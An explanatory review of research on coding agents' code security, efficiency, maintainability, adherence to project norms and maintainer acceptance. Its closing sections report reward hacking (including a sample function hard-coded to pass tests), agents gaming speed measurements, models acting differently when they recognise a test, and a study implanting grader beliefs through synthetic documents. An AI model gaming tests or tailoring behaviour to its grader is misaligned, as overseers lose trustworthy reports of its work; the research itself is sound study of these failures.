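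Agents can often write more secure code than they do by default. Wu and colleagues repeated the tasks for four of the models with one added sentence asking for secure code. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained 16 to 17 points, with little change in how often the code worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one point. Scores for preventing exposure of private information and requests to attackers' addresses remained among the lowest.

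On SusVibes, by contrast, the original prompts already included a general security reminder. When Zhao and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4 which type of weakness to avoid, its secure rate rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. A model can recognise the name of a weakness and still fail to identify where it would arise in a particular project.

Wu and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook these dangers because the industry focuses on training them to pass tests. But they did not compare models before and after such training, and their audit of 120 failed attempts suggests that pretraining also contributes. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the security hole, and sometimes replaced a strict check with a looser one. Claude Fable 5 copied the original code word for word more often than any other model. A pass/fail reward would not discourage copying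 these insecure human solutions, because the original code passes every functional test.

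## Do agents write code that is efficient and easy to maintain?

Inefficient code usually passes its tests, as the shop's query-per-item patch did. Badly organised code usually passes too, because the difficulty comes later, when someone has to change it. So in theory, pass/fail training should have little effect on how efficient or maintainable a model's code is. One experiment comes close to testing this for efficiency by comparing the same model before training, after training on correctness, and after training on correctness and speed.

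### Training with and without a reward for speed

*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in which speed matters, such as filtering large tables or sorting on a graphics processor. Each task has correctness tests, a plain working program called the baseline, and a faster program written by a human expert. Training rewarded one copy of the model only for passing the tests, and another copy for speed as well. The starting model and both copies then attempted 306 new tasks of kinds that did not appear in training.

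The speed reward depends mainly on how much of the gap between the baseline and the expert's program the model closes:

```
share of gap closed = (baseline time − model's time) / (baseline time − expert's time)
```

If the baseline takes ten seconds, the expert's program takes two and the model's takes four, the model has closed 6/8 of the gap and scores 0.75. It gets a bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline and would get another 0.10 for matching the expert. A correct program always scores at least 0.15, and a wrong one scores at most 0.10 however fast it runs.

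Jing and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of programs:

| | Before training | Pass/fail reward | Reward for speed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, of 306 | 34 | 153 | 167 |
| Correct but no faster than the baseline | 9 | 56 | 25 |
| – as a share of correct programs | 26.5% | 36.6% | 15.0% |
| At least as fast as the expert's program | 17 | 50 | 79 |

The share of slow programs rose after pass/fail training, but this may reflect harder tasks rather than erosion. The starting model solved only 34 tasks, and these were probably the easier ones, where a fast solution may also be easier to find. If the pass/fail copy solved the same 34 tasks and again wrote nine slow programs for them, then 47 of its other 119 solutions were slow, or about 40%, and the overall share rose only because the model now solved harder tasks. The starting share is also based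 on so few programs that three or four more slow ones would have removed the difference.

The number of correct programs that beat the baseline rose from 25 to 97, so fast programs did not become rarer either. In Ke and colleagues' experiments, small correct repairs usually did become rarer, which is much clearer evidence of erosion.

The gap between the two trained copies is the stronger result. Both solved about half of the tasks, so the tasks they solved were probably similarly difficult. But 37% of the pass/fail copy's correct programs were slow, compared with 15% for the copy that was also trained on speed. The same model could therefore have learned to write faster code than it did with the pass/fail reward alone, whether or not that reward also damaged an existing habit.

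Unlike the other reward, the speed reward also gave partial credit to failed programs that compiled or ran. A copy trained for speed without this credit solved 121 tasks and was slow on 26 of them, or 21%. That is still well below 37%, so the partial credit doesn't explain the gap. But each reward had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

A program that is slow by this measure may still meet the norm of reasonable efficiency. The baseline is working code that nobody has optimised, and a competent programmer might write something just as slow for everyday use. The measure mainly shows whether a model looks for improvements when they are available. GPT-5.4 found them more often than the pass/fail copy did. It solved 239 of the 306 tasks and was slow on 46 of those, or 19%, so a capable model can avoid writing slow code even on the harder tasks.

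### Speed on contest problems

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* makes a similar comparison on programming-contest problems, for which many human solutions exist. Its main test is whether a program is correct and also ranks in the faster half of the human solutions. The arrows below go from the model trained with a pass/fail reward to the one trained with a speed requirement as well:

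| Model | Correct | Correct and in the faster half | Faster half, as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.5% → 46.2% | 18.0% → 31.3% | 41% → 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.8% → 55.7% | 21.1% → 39.6% | 39% → 71% |
| CWM 32B | 69.8% → 70.2% | 30.7% → 50.4% | 44% → 72% |

After pass/fail training, a correct program was a little more likely to be in the slower half of human competitors' solutions than in the faster half. When training also required speed, the programs became much faster and were no less often correct. The models trained for speed also had extra tests with larger inputs, but these explain little of the gain. When the 7B model trained on the extra tests with a pass/fail reward, 44% of its correct programs were in the faster half. Without scores from before reinforcement learning, we can't tell whether pass/fail training made the models' code slower.

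Program speed is hard to measure reliably, which helps explain why a developer might leave it out of the reward. The contests' original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could change which program seemed faster. When the researchers reran unchanged programs on the busy machines used for training, the programs' rank among human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. Adding measured time to the reward on those tests barely helped. The researchers had to write longer tests, run them on separate machines, and keep correctness as a condition of the reward, because models rewarded for speed alone ended up solving no problems.

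### How close agents come to expert speed

Most efficiency benchmarks compare models with human experts. *EffiBench-X* (2025) tested 26 models, now old, in six programming languages, and the best reached about 62% of the experts' efficiency. Jing and colleagues used some of the same problems to check whether their training for faster code carried over. It did so only slightly. On problems the model solved both before and after training, its programs became 3.9% faster on average.

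In two other benchmarks, each task starts from a change in which a developer made a real software library faster. The agent gets the earlier version and has to speed it up without breaking anything. *PerfAgent* (2026), which uses both benchmarks, divides the agent's speedup by the developer's. If the developer made a calculation six times faster and the agent makes it three times faster, the ratio is 0.5.

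*SWE-fficiency* (2025) has 498 tasks from nine libraries and reports this ratio. *GSO* (2025) has 102 tasks and is stricter. According to GSO's leaderboard, an attempt succeeds only if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the human speedup. In Kadam's tests of thirteen current models, the leading ones still fell well short of the experts:

| Model | GSO tasks solved | Share of expert speedup on SWE-fficiency |
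|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21% | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20% | 52% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 16% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4% | 9% |

On SWE-fficiency this is rapid progress. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* cites figures from when the benchmark was new, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct patches for 81% of the tasks but achieved only 4.1% of the expert speedup. The trend on GSO is less clear. According to GSO's winter update (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, but Kadam measured a lower score for its successor. The two evaluations may have differed in how they ran the agents or treated cheating. Shetty and Jain (2025), two of GSO's developers, found that up to 30% of a model's attempts gamed the speed measurement while passing the correctness tests.

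The measurements are also unstable. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* describes an audit of two benchmarks, SWE-fficiency and GSO, that reran the developers' own patches on four common types of cloud machine. The patches met the benchmark's own rules on every machine for 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, but for only 39 of GSO's 102. Eight agents appear in both official rankings, which put nine of the 28 possible pairs in opposite order. The scores can distinguish Claude Opus 5.5 from Gemma 4 31B, but they can't reliably distinguish it from GPT-6.1 Sol.

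Falling short of these experts is weak evidence that agents neglect efficiency, for two reasons. First, the developers already knew where time was being lost, and their changes were good enough for someone to build a benchmark from them. Most working programmers would fall short too. Second, the agents knew that speed was the goal, so the results measure skill, not what an agent does when nobody mentions speed. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) removes the first problem but not the second. Its 32 tasks come from scientific programs and supercomputing competitions, and agents have to find opportunities to speed up the code themselves. The 16 agents it tested differ in how large a speedup they achieve.

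### When agents extend their own code

Poor structure does harm mainly when a program has to be changed. To measure that harm, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own programs, across 36 problems with 196 stages in total. The agent writes the first version from scratch. At each later stage it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program should do, which leaves the internal design to the agent. The agent never sees the tests.

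In one problem, the agent must build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of that code.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of deterioration. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions which are already complex:

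```
weight of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
structural erosion   = weight of functions with complexity above 10 / weight of all functions
```

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, and each added `if` or loop usually raises it by one. A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its line count. Suppose a program has eight functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 4. Each has a weight of 4 × 5 = 20, for a total of 160. A ninth function has 100 lines and a complexity of 16, so its weight is 16 × 10 = 160. That is half of the program's total weight, so its erosion is 0.5. If an agent then adds a feature by putting ten more branches and 44 more lines into the ninth function, that function's weight rises to 26 × 12 = 312 and erosion rises to 0.66. Putting the feature into several small functions would have lowered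 erosion instead.

Across 15 models, erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function handled each of seven command-line options with its own pair of nearly identical branches, when one shared helper would have been enough. No agent passed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages.

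Training on separate tasks with a pass/fail reward gives an agent little reason to avoid this, because each attempt ends before anyone has to build on the code. Writing a separate helper function uses tokens now and would only help in a later task. If training covered several stages in a row, poor structure might cause the agent to fail later tests. But Orlanski and colleagues tested finished products, so they can't say how much of the problem comes from training.

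### Comparison with human projects

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each project's history:

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Structural erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

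The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the human code and twice as eroded. Famous, carefully maintained projects did little to improve the human scores, since projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub scored almost the same, with verbosity of 0.21 and erosion of 0.33.

The difference in growth is harder to interpret because an agent's step is a whole new feature, while a human project's step is the interval between two randomly chosen commits, which may contain a trivial correction or months of work. The agents were also building small programs from scratch, while most of the people were maintaining existing ones.

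The measure of verbosity may also be biased, since some of its 137 patterns come from wasteful code that people had seen agents write. This could inflate the agents' verbosity scores, but it doesn't explain why they rose during the runs, because duplicated code grew by 96% while the density of lines matching the patterns grew by only 0.3%. A better comparison would have programmers build the same 36 programs from the same specifications, without knowing what comes next. They would probably take some of the same shortcuts, though perhaps fewer.

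Agents can write cleaner programs when asked. Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models a prompt listing kinds of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, which is below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The guidance made the code cleaner at the start but did not slow its decline. Across models and prompts, quality still worsened by about 1.3 percentage points per stage. GPT-5.4 was the only exception, as its code improved over its runs. With the guidance, GPT-5.5 also passed all the tests at fewer stages, 9.2% instead of 14.8%.

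A model that follows the advice at each stage can still end up with a poor design, because the advice concerns the code it is about to write. To prevent the decline, the model has to notice when the existing design no longer fits and reorganise it before adding more code. Human programmers often put this off too, as the 53% of projects with rising erosion suggests.

### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

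Benchmarks leave out the people who review and correct an agent's work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) includes them by studying open-source projects that adopted Cursor's coding assistant. It uses difference in differences, a method that takes the change in each project after adoption and subtracts the change over the same months in similar projects that had not adopted Cursor or did so only later. This helps separate the tool's effect from whatever else changed in that time.

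For example, if complexity rose by 30% in the projects that adopted Cursor and by 10% in the others over the same period, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. That assumption fails if teams adopt Cursor because they are about to start an ambitious new feature, since their code would have become more complex anyway.

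The study found that development sped up greatly but only temporarily, while code complexity and warnings from code-checking tools rose substantially and stayed higher. This pattern fits the SlopCodeBench results and suggests that the maintainers did not fix all the problems the assistant introduced. Kadam cites another study with a similar implication, in which 22.7% of the problems introduced by AI-written commits were still present in the latest version of the code.

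The Cursor study measures how a tool affects a team, so it can't separate the effects of the model's coding habits from those of people accepting more code than they can review carefully. The comparison projects probably also mixed human work with output from earlier AI tools, so the estimate compares using an agent with ordinary practice at the time, not with purely human programming. It also covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

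### Newer models write cleaner code, but not faster code

More capable models now write more maintainable code by default. Kadam gave thirteen models ordinary programming tasks, with no request for quality, and compared the results with each model's success on recent contest problems. These are six of the thirteen:

| Model | Contest problems solved | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Efficiency score | Erosion on SlopCodeBench |
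|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 21.4 | 78.1 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67% | 21.1 | 80.4 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 67% | 22.6 | 76.3 | 0.36 |
| MiniMax M3 | 41% | 26.1 | 76.9 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28% | 26.5 | 78.1 | 0.57 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22% | 29.2 | 79.4 | 0.57 |

Across all thirteen models, the correlation between contest success and maintainability issues was −0.96, so the models that solved more problems had fewer issues. Security improved with contest success about as consistently. Efficiency was only weakly correlated with contest success, at 0.22 when measured by the number of instructions a program executes and 0.15 when measured by running time. Correlations from thirteen models are imprecise, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved two and a half times as many contest problems as Gemma 4 31B, and their ordinary code was equally efficient.

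The SlopCodeBench comparison, in which agents' code had twice the human level of erosion, no longer fairly describes the best models. Kadam reports an erosion score of 0.33 for Claude Opus 5.5, about the same as the human average of 0.34, whereas Orlanski and colleagues measured 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of this drop may come from differences in how the two evaluations ran the agents. Kadam doesn't report whether erosion still grows from one stage to the next, or how verbose the code is.

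Stronger models do produce faster code when speed is the task. Kadam found that scores on GSO and SWE-fficiency correlated with the ability to complete long programming tasks at 0.95 and 0.98, respectively. These models are evidently better at making programs fast, but they seem not to use that skill on ordinary requests, though short functions may also give them less opportunity to use it than large libraries do.

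This is roughly what one would expect if pass/fail training makes code correct more often but doesn't change its efficiency. Maintainability might improve because orderly code helps a model keep its code working through a long task, or because some companies, such as Cursor, reward style directly. Kadam compared finished models, so his results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The improvement in maintainability is also open to dispute. Kadam's counts include programs that fail their tests, and a failing program can look tidy because it is short or incomplete. He also cites a 2026 audit that found that more capable models write more bloated code, with parts that depend too heavily on one another. The trend across models doesn't guarantee that each new version is better. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, reported that Claude Sonnet 4 passed 6.3% more tests than Claude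 3.7 Sonnet, but the severity of its bugs rose by 93%.

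## Do agents follow a project's own conventions, and would its maintainers accept their work?

Maintainers judge new code by their own project's rules as well as by measures that apply to every project, such as duplication and complexity. For example, one project requires a changelog entry with every change, and another requires all warnings to go through a particular function. A model has probably never seen the rules for a company's private code, and a famous open-source project may have changed its rules since the model was trained. An agent therefore has to look for the current rules in the project's files, and pass/fail training seldom rewards that effort.

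### How many project norms agents follow

He and colleagues measured how often agents follow such rules on 121 tasks, each requiring a new feature in one of six Python projects. They identified 160 norms from the projects' documentation, settings and code, and wrote automatic checks for them. About eight norms apply to a typical task, and in roughly two-thirds of cases the task description doesn't state the norm.

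They tested three lightweight models with and without a list of the project's norms. A separate program prepared the list in advance by reading the project's documents, inferring further norms from its code and checking each one against the evidence. The table gives the average share of applicable norms that a patch followed, without the list and then with it:

| Kind of norm | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
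|---|---|---|---|
| All norms | 66% → 73% | 64% → 69% | 58% → 63% |
| Contribution norms (tests, documentation, changelog, style) | 34% → 49% | 32% → 43% | 25% → 33% |
| Behavioural norms (what the program does) | 96% → 96% | 95% → 94% | 88% → 90% |
| Norms the task description omits | 52% → 61% | 50% → 56% | 43% → 50% |

Without the list, the agents followed nearly all the behavioural norms but only a quarter to a third of the contribution norms. Pass/fail training could produce this pattern, since functional tests often catch a breach of a behavioural norm but not a missing changelog entry. A simpler explanation is that an agent has to read the code it is changing but may never open the file that contains the contribution rules. He and colleagues didn't test versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, or give the same tasks to human newcomers, who presumably also forget changelog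 entries.

Qwen 3.5 Flash's Jinja patch lacked the changelog entry that the project's contribution guide requires. It did meet two of the guide's other requirements, with tests in two files and a note about the change in the function's own documentation.

The Tiktoken patch could cause more trouble because it affects what users can do. The task required DeepSeek V4 Flash to preserve the repair of malformed characters during ordinary encoding, and it did. But the chunked encoding it added sends text straight to an encoder that can't accept those characters. A programmer who understood the comment beside the repair would have seen that the new code needed the repair too.

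Few patches both passed the functional tests and followed every applicable norm. DeepSeek's patches passed the tests on 72 tasks, but only four of those patches also followed every norm. For Qwen it was three of 54, and for Gemini one of 37. These figures are lower than the compliance rates partly because each task has many norms. An agent that follows each of eight norms two-thirds of the time, independently of the others, will follow all eight about 4% of the time.

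The list raised compliance with contribution norms by 8 to 15 percentage points. He and colleagues also gave the agents automatically generated documentation about how each project works, but this did not consistently help. So the agents seem to have lacked explicit rules more than a general understanding of the code. The list fully covered only 22% of the norms in the evaluation, so a more complete one might have helped more. The projects were small and each model attempted each task only once, so stronger agents in larger projects could behave differently.

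### What maintainers reject

An automatic check can detect a missing changelog entry but can't determine whether a maintainer would accept the patch. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has studied this twice. In the earlier study (METR, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects with strict standards. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one didn't work correctly. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task.

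For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool) to review 296 agent patches for old issues in their own projects. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades patches with the tests from the developers' original fix. Of the patches, 265 had passed these tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether the tests were rejecting good work, which happened on only one of 27 issues.

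METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It asked them to accept each one or request changes as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get a corrected score of 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the tests. On average, a model's corrected score was 24 percentage points below its benchmark score.

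The correction is imprecise because it rests on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected score in the example between 42% and 62%. The comparison also favours human contributors, who can usually revise their work after feedback, whereas the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems.

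Many of the rejections had nothing to do with tacit norms. Maintainers chose a main reason for each one:

- **Code quality:** the patch was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's standards.
- **Damage to other code:** the patch broke something elsewhere in the project.
- **Core functionality:** the patch didn't resolve the issue, or had bugs.

Only the code-quality rejections are clearly about norms. The others mostly concern wrong behaviour that the tests missed. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR described basic functional errors as "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. The results therefore don't show that half of all working patches breach a project's norms. However, the code-quality figures probably miss some breaches, because a patch that was both wrong and badly written counts under only one reason.

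The mix of reasons varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often but wrote more patches that maintainers rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models, which fits the heavy over-editing that Zhu and colleagues measured in it.

If newer training methods were steadily eroding the norms, the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions should grow over time. In METR's data it grew by 9.6 percentage points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the benchmark when they were released, the estimate falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is not evidence of a trend.

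### Maintainers' standards and newer models

METR's *Notes*, which lists its research updates up to mid-November 2026, includes no repeat of the maintainer study with newer models. The closest substitutes are benchmarks in which experienced developers write down in advance what they would refuse to merge.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on. These can cover the size or design of a change as well as whether it works. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

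One task asks the agent to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output is correct now, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only their first lines will go there. The project's maintainer made this a blocker, although a test that compares the printed output would not detect it.

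On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses a similar method on 100 tasks from 87 projects. Practising engineers wrote the change requests, and some criteria represent what a maintainer would refuse to merge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on these tasks and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%.

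The best current agents therefore fall well short of these standards, but the scores don't show how much of the shortfall comes from breaking norms, because both benchmarks combine correctness with other requirements and use deliberately difficult tasks. Their scores also can't be compared with METR's result, since the maintainers in METR's study reviewed mostly small fixes that had already passed their tests. FrontierCode's original prompts included the project's guidelines on testing and style, so some of the norms it checks were not tacit.

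### Why projects turn down agents' pull requests

Agents also submit many pull requests to real projects, where maintainers decide what to merge. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports acceptance rates from 2025 for projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Projects accepted 86% of requests from OpenAI's Codex, 83% from people, 75% from Cursor, 71% from Claude Code, and 55% each from Devin and GitHub Copilot. People use these agents for different tasks in different projects, so the rates are a poor way to rank the agents' code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a closer comparison, in which projects merged requests made with Claude Code less often than requests the same developers wrote themselves.

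To find out why projects reject requests, Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 109 rejected requests from each of the five agents and 109 from people. These were some of the reasons:

| Reason for rejection | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation given | 69.0% | 62.4% |
| Project chose another solution | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Request became inactive | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Only an experiment | 2.9% | 0.9% |
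| Too large to review | 1.5% | 0% |
| Bugs or broken compatibility | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Poor design | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Many of these rejections reflect how the project works or how somebody used the agent. Devin accounts for 35 of the 41 inactive agent requests, and it can automatically close requests that nobody has acted on. In another case, the author only wanted to see how Copilot would handle a problem and never meant to merge the result.

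Excessive size is the reason most closely related to a tacit norm. It applied to eight agent requests, seven of them from Claude Code, and to no human requests. But if it applied to human requests at the agents' rate of 1.5%, a sample of 109 would contain no such cases about one time in five.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, also found that rejection is a poor measure of an agent's work. They inspected 353 rejected pull requests that showed signs of human review. In 36%, the agent had clearly failed, such as when tests failed or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 31% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicate requests, and 33% had no visible reason. Breaches of norms may have caused some of the unexplained rejections, since a busy maintainer can close a messy patch without comment.

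When maintainers give reasons, style is seldom the main one. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), style or formatting accounted for 3.7% of rejections, failed tests or poor test coverage for 4.1%, and inactivity for 12.3%.

Differences in the approval process can also make agents look worse. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that projects merged 41% of agents' pull requests for fixing performance problems and 80% of people's. When a reviewer had approved the request, the rates were almost equal, at 95% for agents and 96% for people. Without approval, they were 12% and 61%. A likely reason is that many of the human contributors belong to the project and can merge their own work without formal approval.

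### What maintainers fix and what they merge

Breaches of a project's norms may be easier to see in the pull requests that maintainers accept, because a reviewer can correct a missing test or a wrong format without rejecting the whole change. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged agent pull requests. In 56 (15%), a reviewer asked the agent for revisions or added corrections directly. These corrections commonly concerned missing tests, the setup of automatic checks or the project's own conventions, rather than the code's core function. Another 79% were merged without any visible correction, although lenient reviewers may have let some breaches through.

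*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes one such correction. Devin changed a file it should have left alone, and the maintainer wrote, "Don't edit this file at all". The next revision still contained some of the changes, so the maintainer had to ask again before merging the request.

Merged pull requests from agents look much like those from people. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent requests with 2,275 merged human ones, taking equal numbers from each project and period. Overall differences in size, number of comments and time to merge were negligible. For example, a randomly chosen agent request was merged faster than a randomly chosen human one about 57% of the time. They also traced later bug fixes to the changes that introduced the bugs. Agents' requests were no more likely than people's to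 have introduced a bug, and in some periods were slightly less likely.

This is good evidence that maintainers are not merging large amounts of unusually faulty agent code. It is weaker evidence about the agents' own habits, because the comparison leaves out everything maintainers rejected and includes code they had corrected. The researchers also did not match the requests by task, and people often give agents simple, well-defined work. Results after merging also differ between products. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects later undid 6.1% of Codex's merged requests, about half the rate for people's requests, but this advantage was not consistent across other agents.

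*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that new tests in agent-supported requests resemble those written by the same project's developers and cover the changed code about as well. But these requests are less likely to update or delete existing tests. An agent can imitate a project's style from nearby test files, but those files don't show which old tests a developer would have revised after the same change.

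## Does reinforcement learning shift a model from the programmer's preferences to the grader's?

Counts of large edits, swallowed errors or missing changelog entries don't show why an agent behaves as it does. An agent whose code returns a price of 0 when the shop's database fails may have lost the norm of keeping errors visible, and so will hide them whatever anyone prefers. Or it may still follow the norm, but only when it expects the grader to reward this. Either kind of agent will write the same patch if it expects the grader to check only that the page loads.

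An agent that has lost the norm will do badly on a benchmark of error handling, so its developers can find the problem. An agent that follows the norm only when it expects the grader to reward it may do well on that benchmark and still hide errors in ordinary work. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what an agent expects the grader to reward and see whether its code changes.

### Reward hacking

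At the extreme, an agent gives up on what the programmer wants and writes code for the tests alone. For the shop, that could look like this:

```python
def lookup_price(db, items):
    if items == ["tea", "jam"]:
        return 700
    return 800
```

This function passes both of the shop's tests and gives the wrong price for almost every other basket. The patch that returned 0 on a database error was less extreme because it gave the right price whenever the database worked.

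*Countdown-Code* (2026) counts a solution as this kind of reward hacking if it copies specific values from the visible tests, or returns fixed values that satisfy those tests and nothing else. Failing hidden tests is not enough on its own, because a genuine attempt can also contain a bug. The paper checks for hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model too weak to pass any test would appear never to hack.

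That caution applies to *SpecBench* (2026), which has agents build large programs. The agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew as the tasks became more complex. *SpecBench* treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking, though some of it is probably ordinary error. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examined what agents did and found that on hard problems, leading models tend to find the answer somewhere instead of working it out. This fits the earlier prediction that shortcuts spread most where honest attempts usually fail. Models differ in how often they take these shortcuts and how far they go.

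Even a clear case of reward hacking doesn't show whether a model has lost a norm or follows it only under some conditions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study a broader tendency they call reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that reward hacking doesn't imply reward-seeking, or the reverse. A model might mark difficult tests as "skip" out of a fixed habit, without reasoning about reward, and a reward-seeking model might write excellent code as long as it expects that to score well.

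### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is the easiest way to test for reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found it unreliable because a model may recognise the stated conflict as a test. When they put the conflict in the user's message, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favoured the grader's style over rival styles by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When they added a short label that prompts models to think about a task's purpose, the figures fell to −9 and −5.

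So they changed what the models had learned instead:

1. They invented opposite preferences for two parties. For example, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, which build a list in one expression, while users prefer for-loops, which add the items one at a time.
2. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents for each party, such as style guides, meeting transcripts and training manuals, that treated the preference as a fact.
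3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. Both copies attempted the same programming tasks, with no mention of the preferences, and the researchers counted how often each copy used comprehensions.

This kind of training repeats a claim across many contexts until the model treats it as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that this method implants a false fact better than training on plain statements of it. The documents describe only what each party prefers. If they had also described AI models following those preferences, the copies might simply have imitated those models.

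The conflict between two parties is essential because a model that learns only that the grader rewards comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them to please the users. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that an EU regulation required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and switched to comprehensions.

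In the full study, the parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it. The researchers chose three features of Python code:

| Feature | One style | Opposite style |
|---|---|---|
| Building a list | Comprehension | For-loop |
| Text strings | Double quotes | Single quotes |
| Error handling | Catch the exception and return a fallback | Stop with an error |

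Error-handling style, which is either fail-soft or fail-fast, is directly related to a tacit norm. The other two features are matters of taste.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose copy A has learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and copy B has learned the reverse. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and Højmark and colleagues compare the logarithms of the odds:

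```
gap = log( odds of a comprehension, copy A ) − log( odds of a comprehension, copy B )
```

If copy A uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs, its odds are 80/20, or 4. If copy B uses them in 50%, its odds are 1. The gap is log 4 − log 1, or about 1.4, in favour of the grader. If the model followed users instead, copy B would use more comprehensions than copy A and the gap would be negative. If both copies used them in 80% of programs, the gap would be zero. The gap therefore shows only whether beliefs about the two parties change the model's choice, not how strongly it prefers a style overall.

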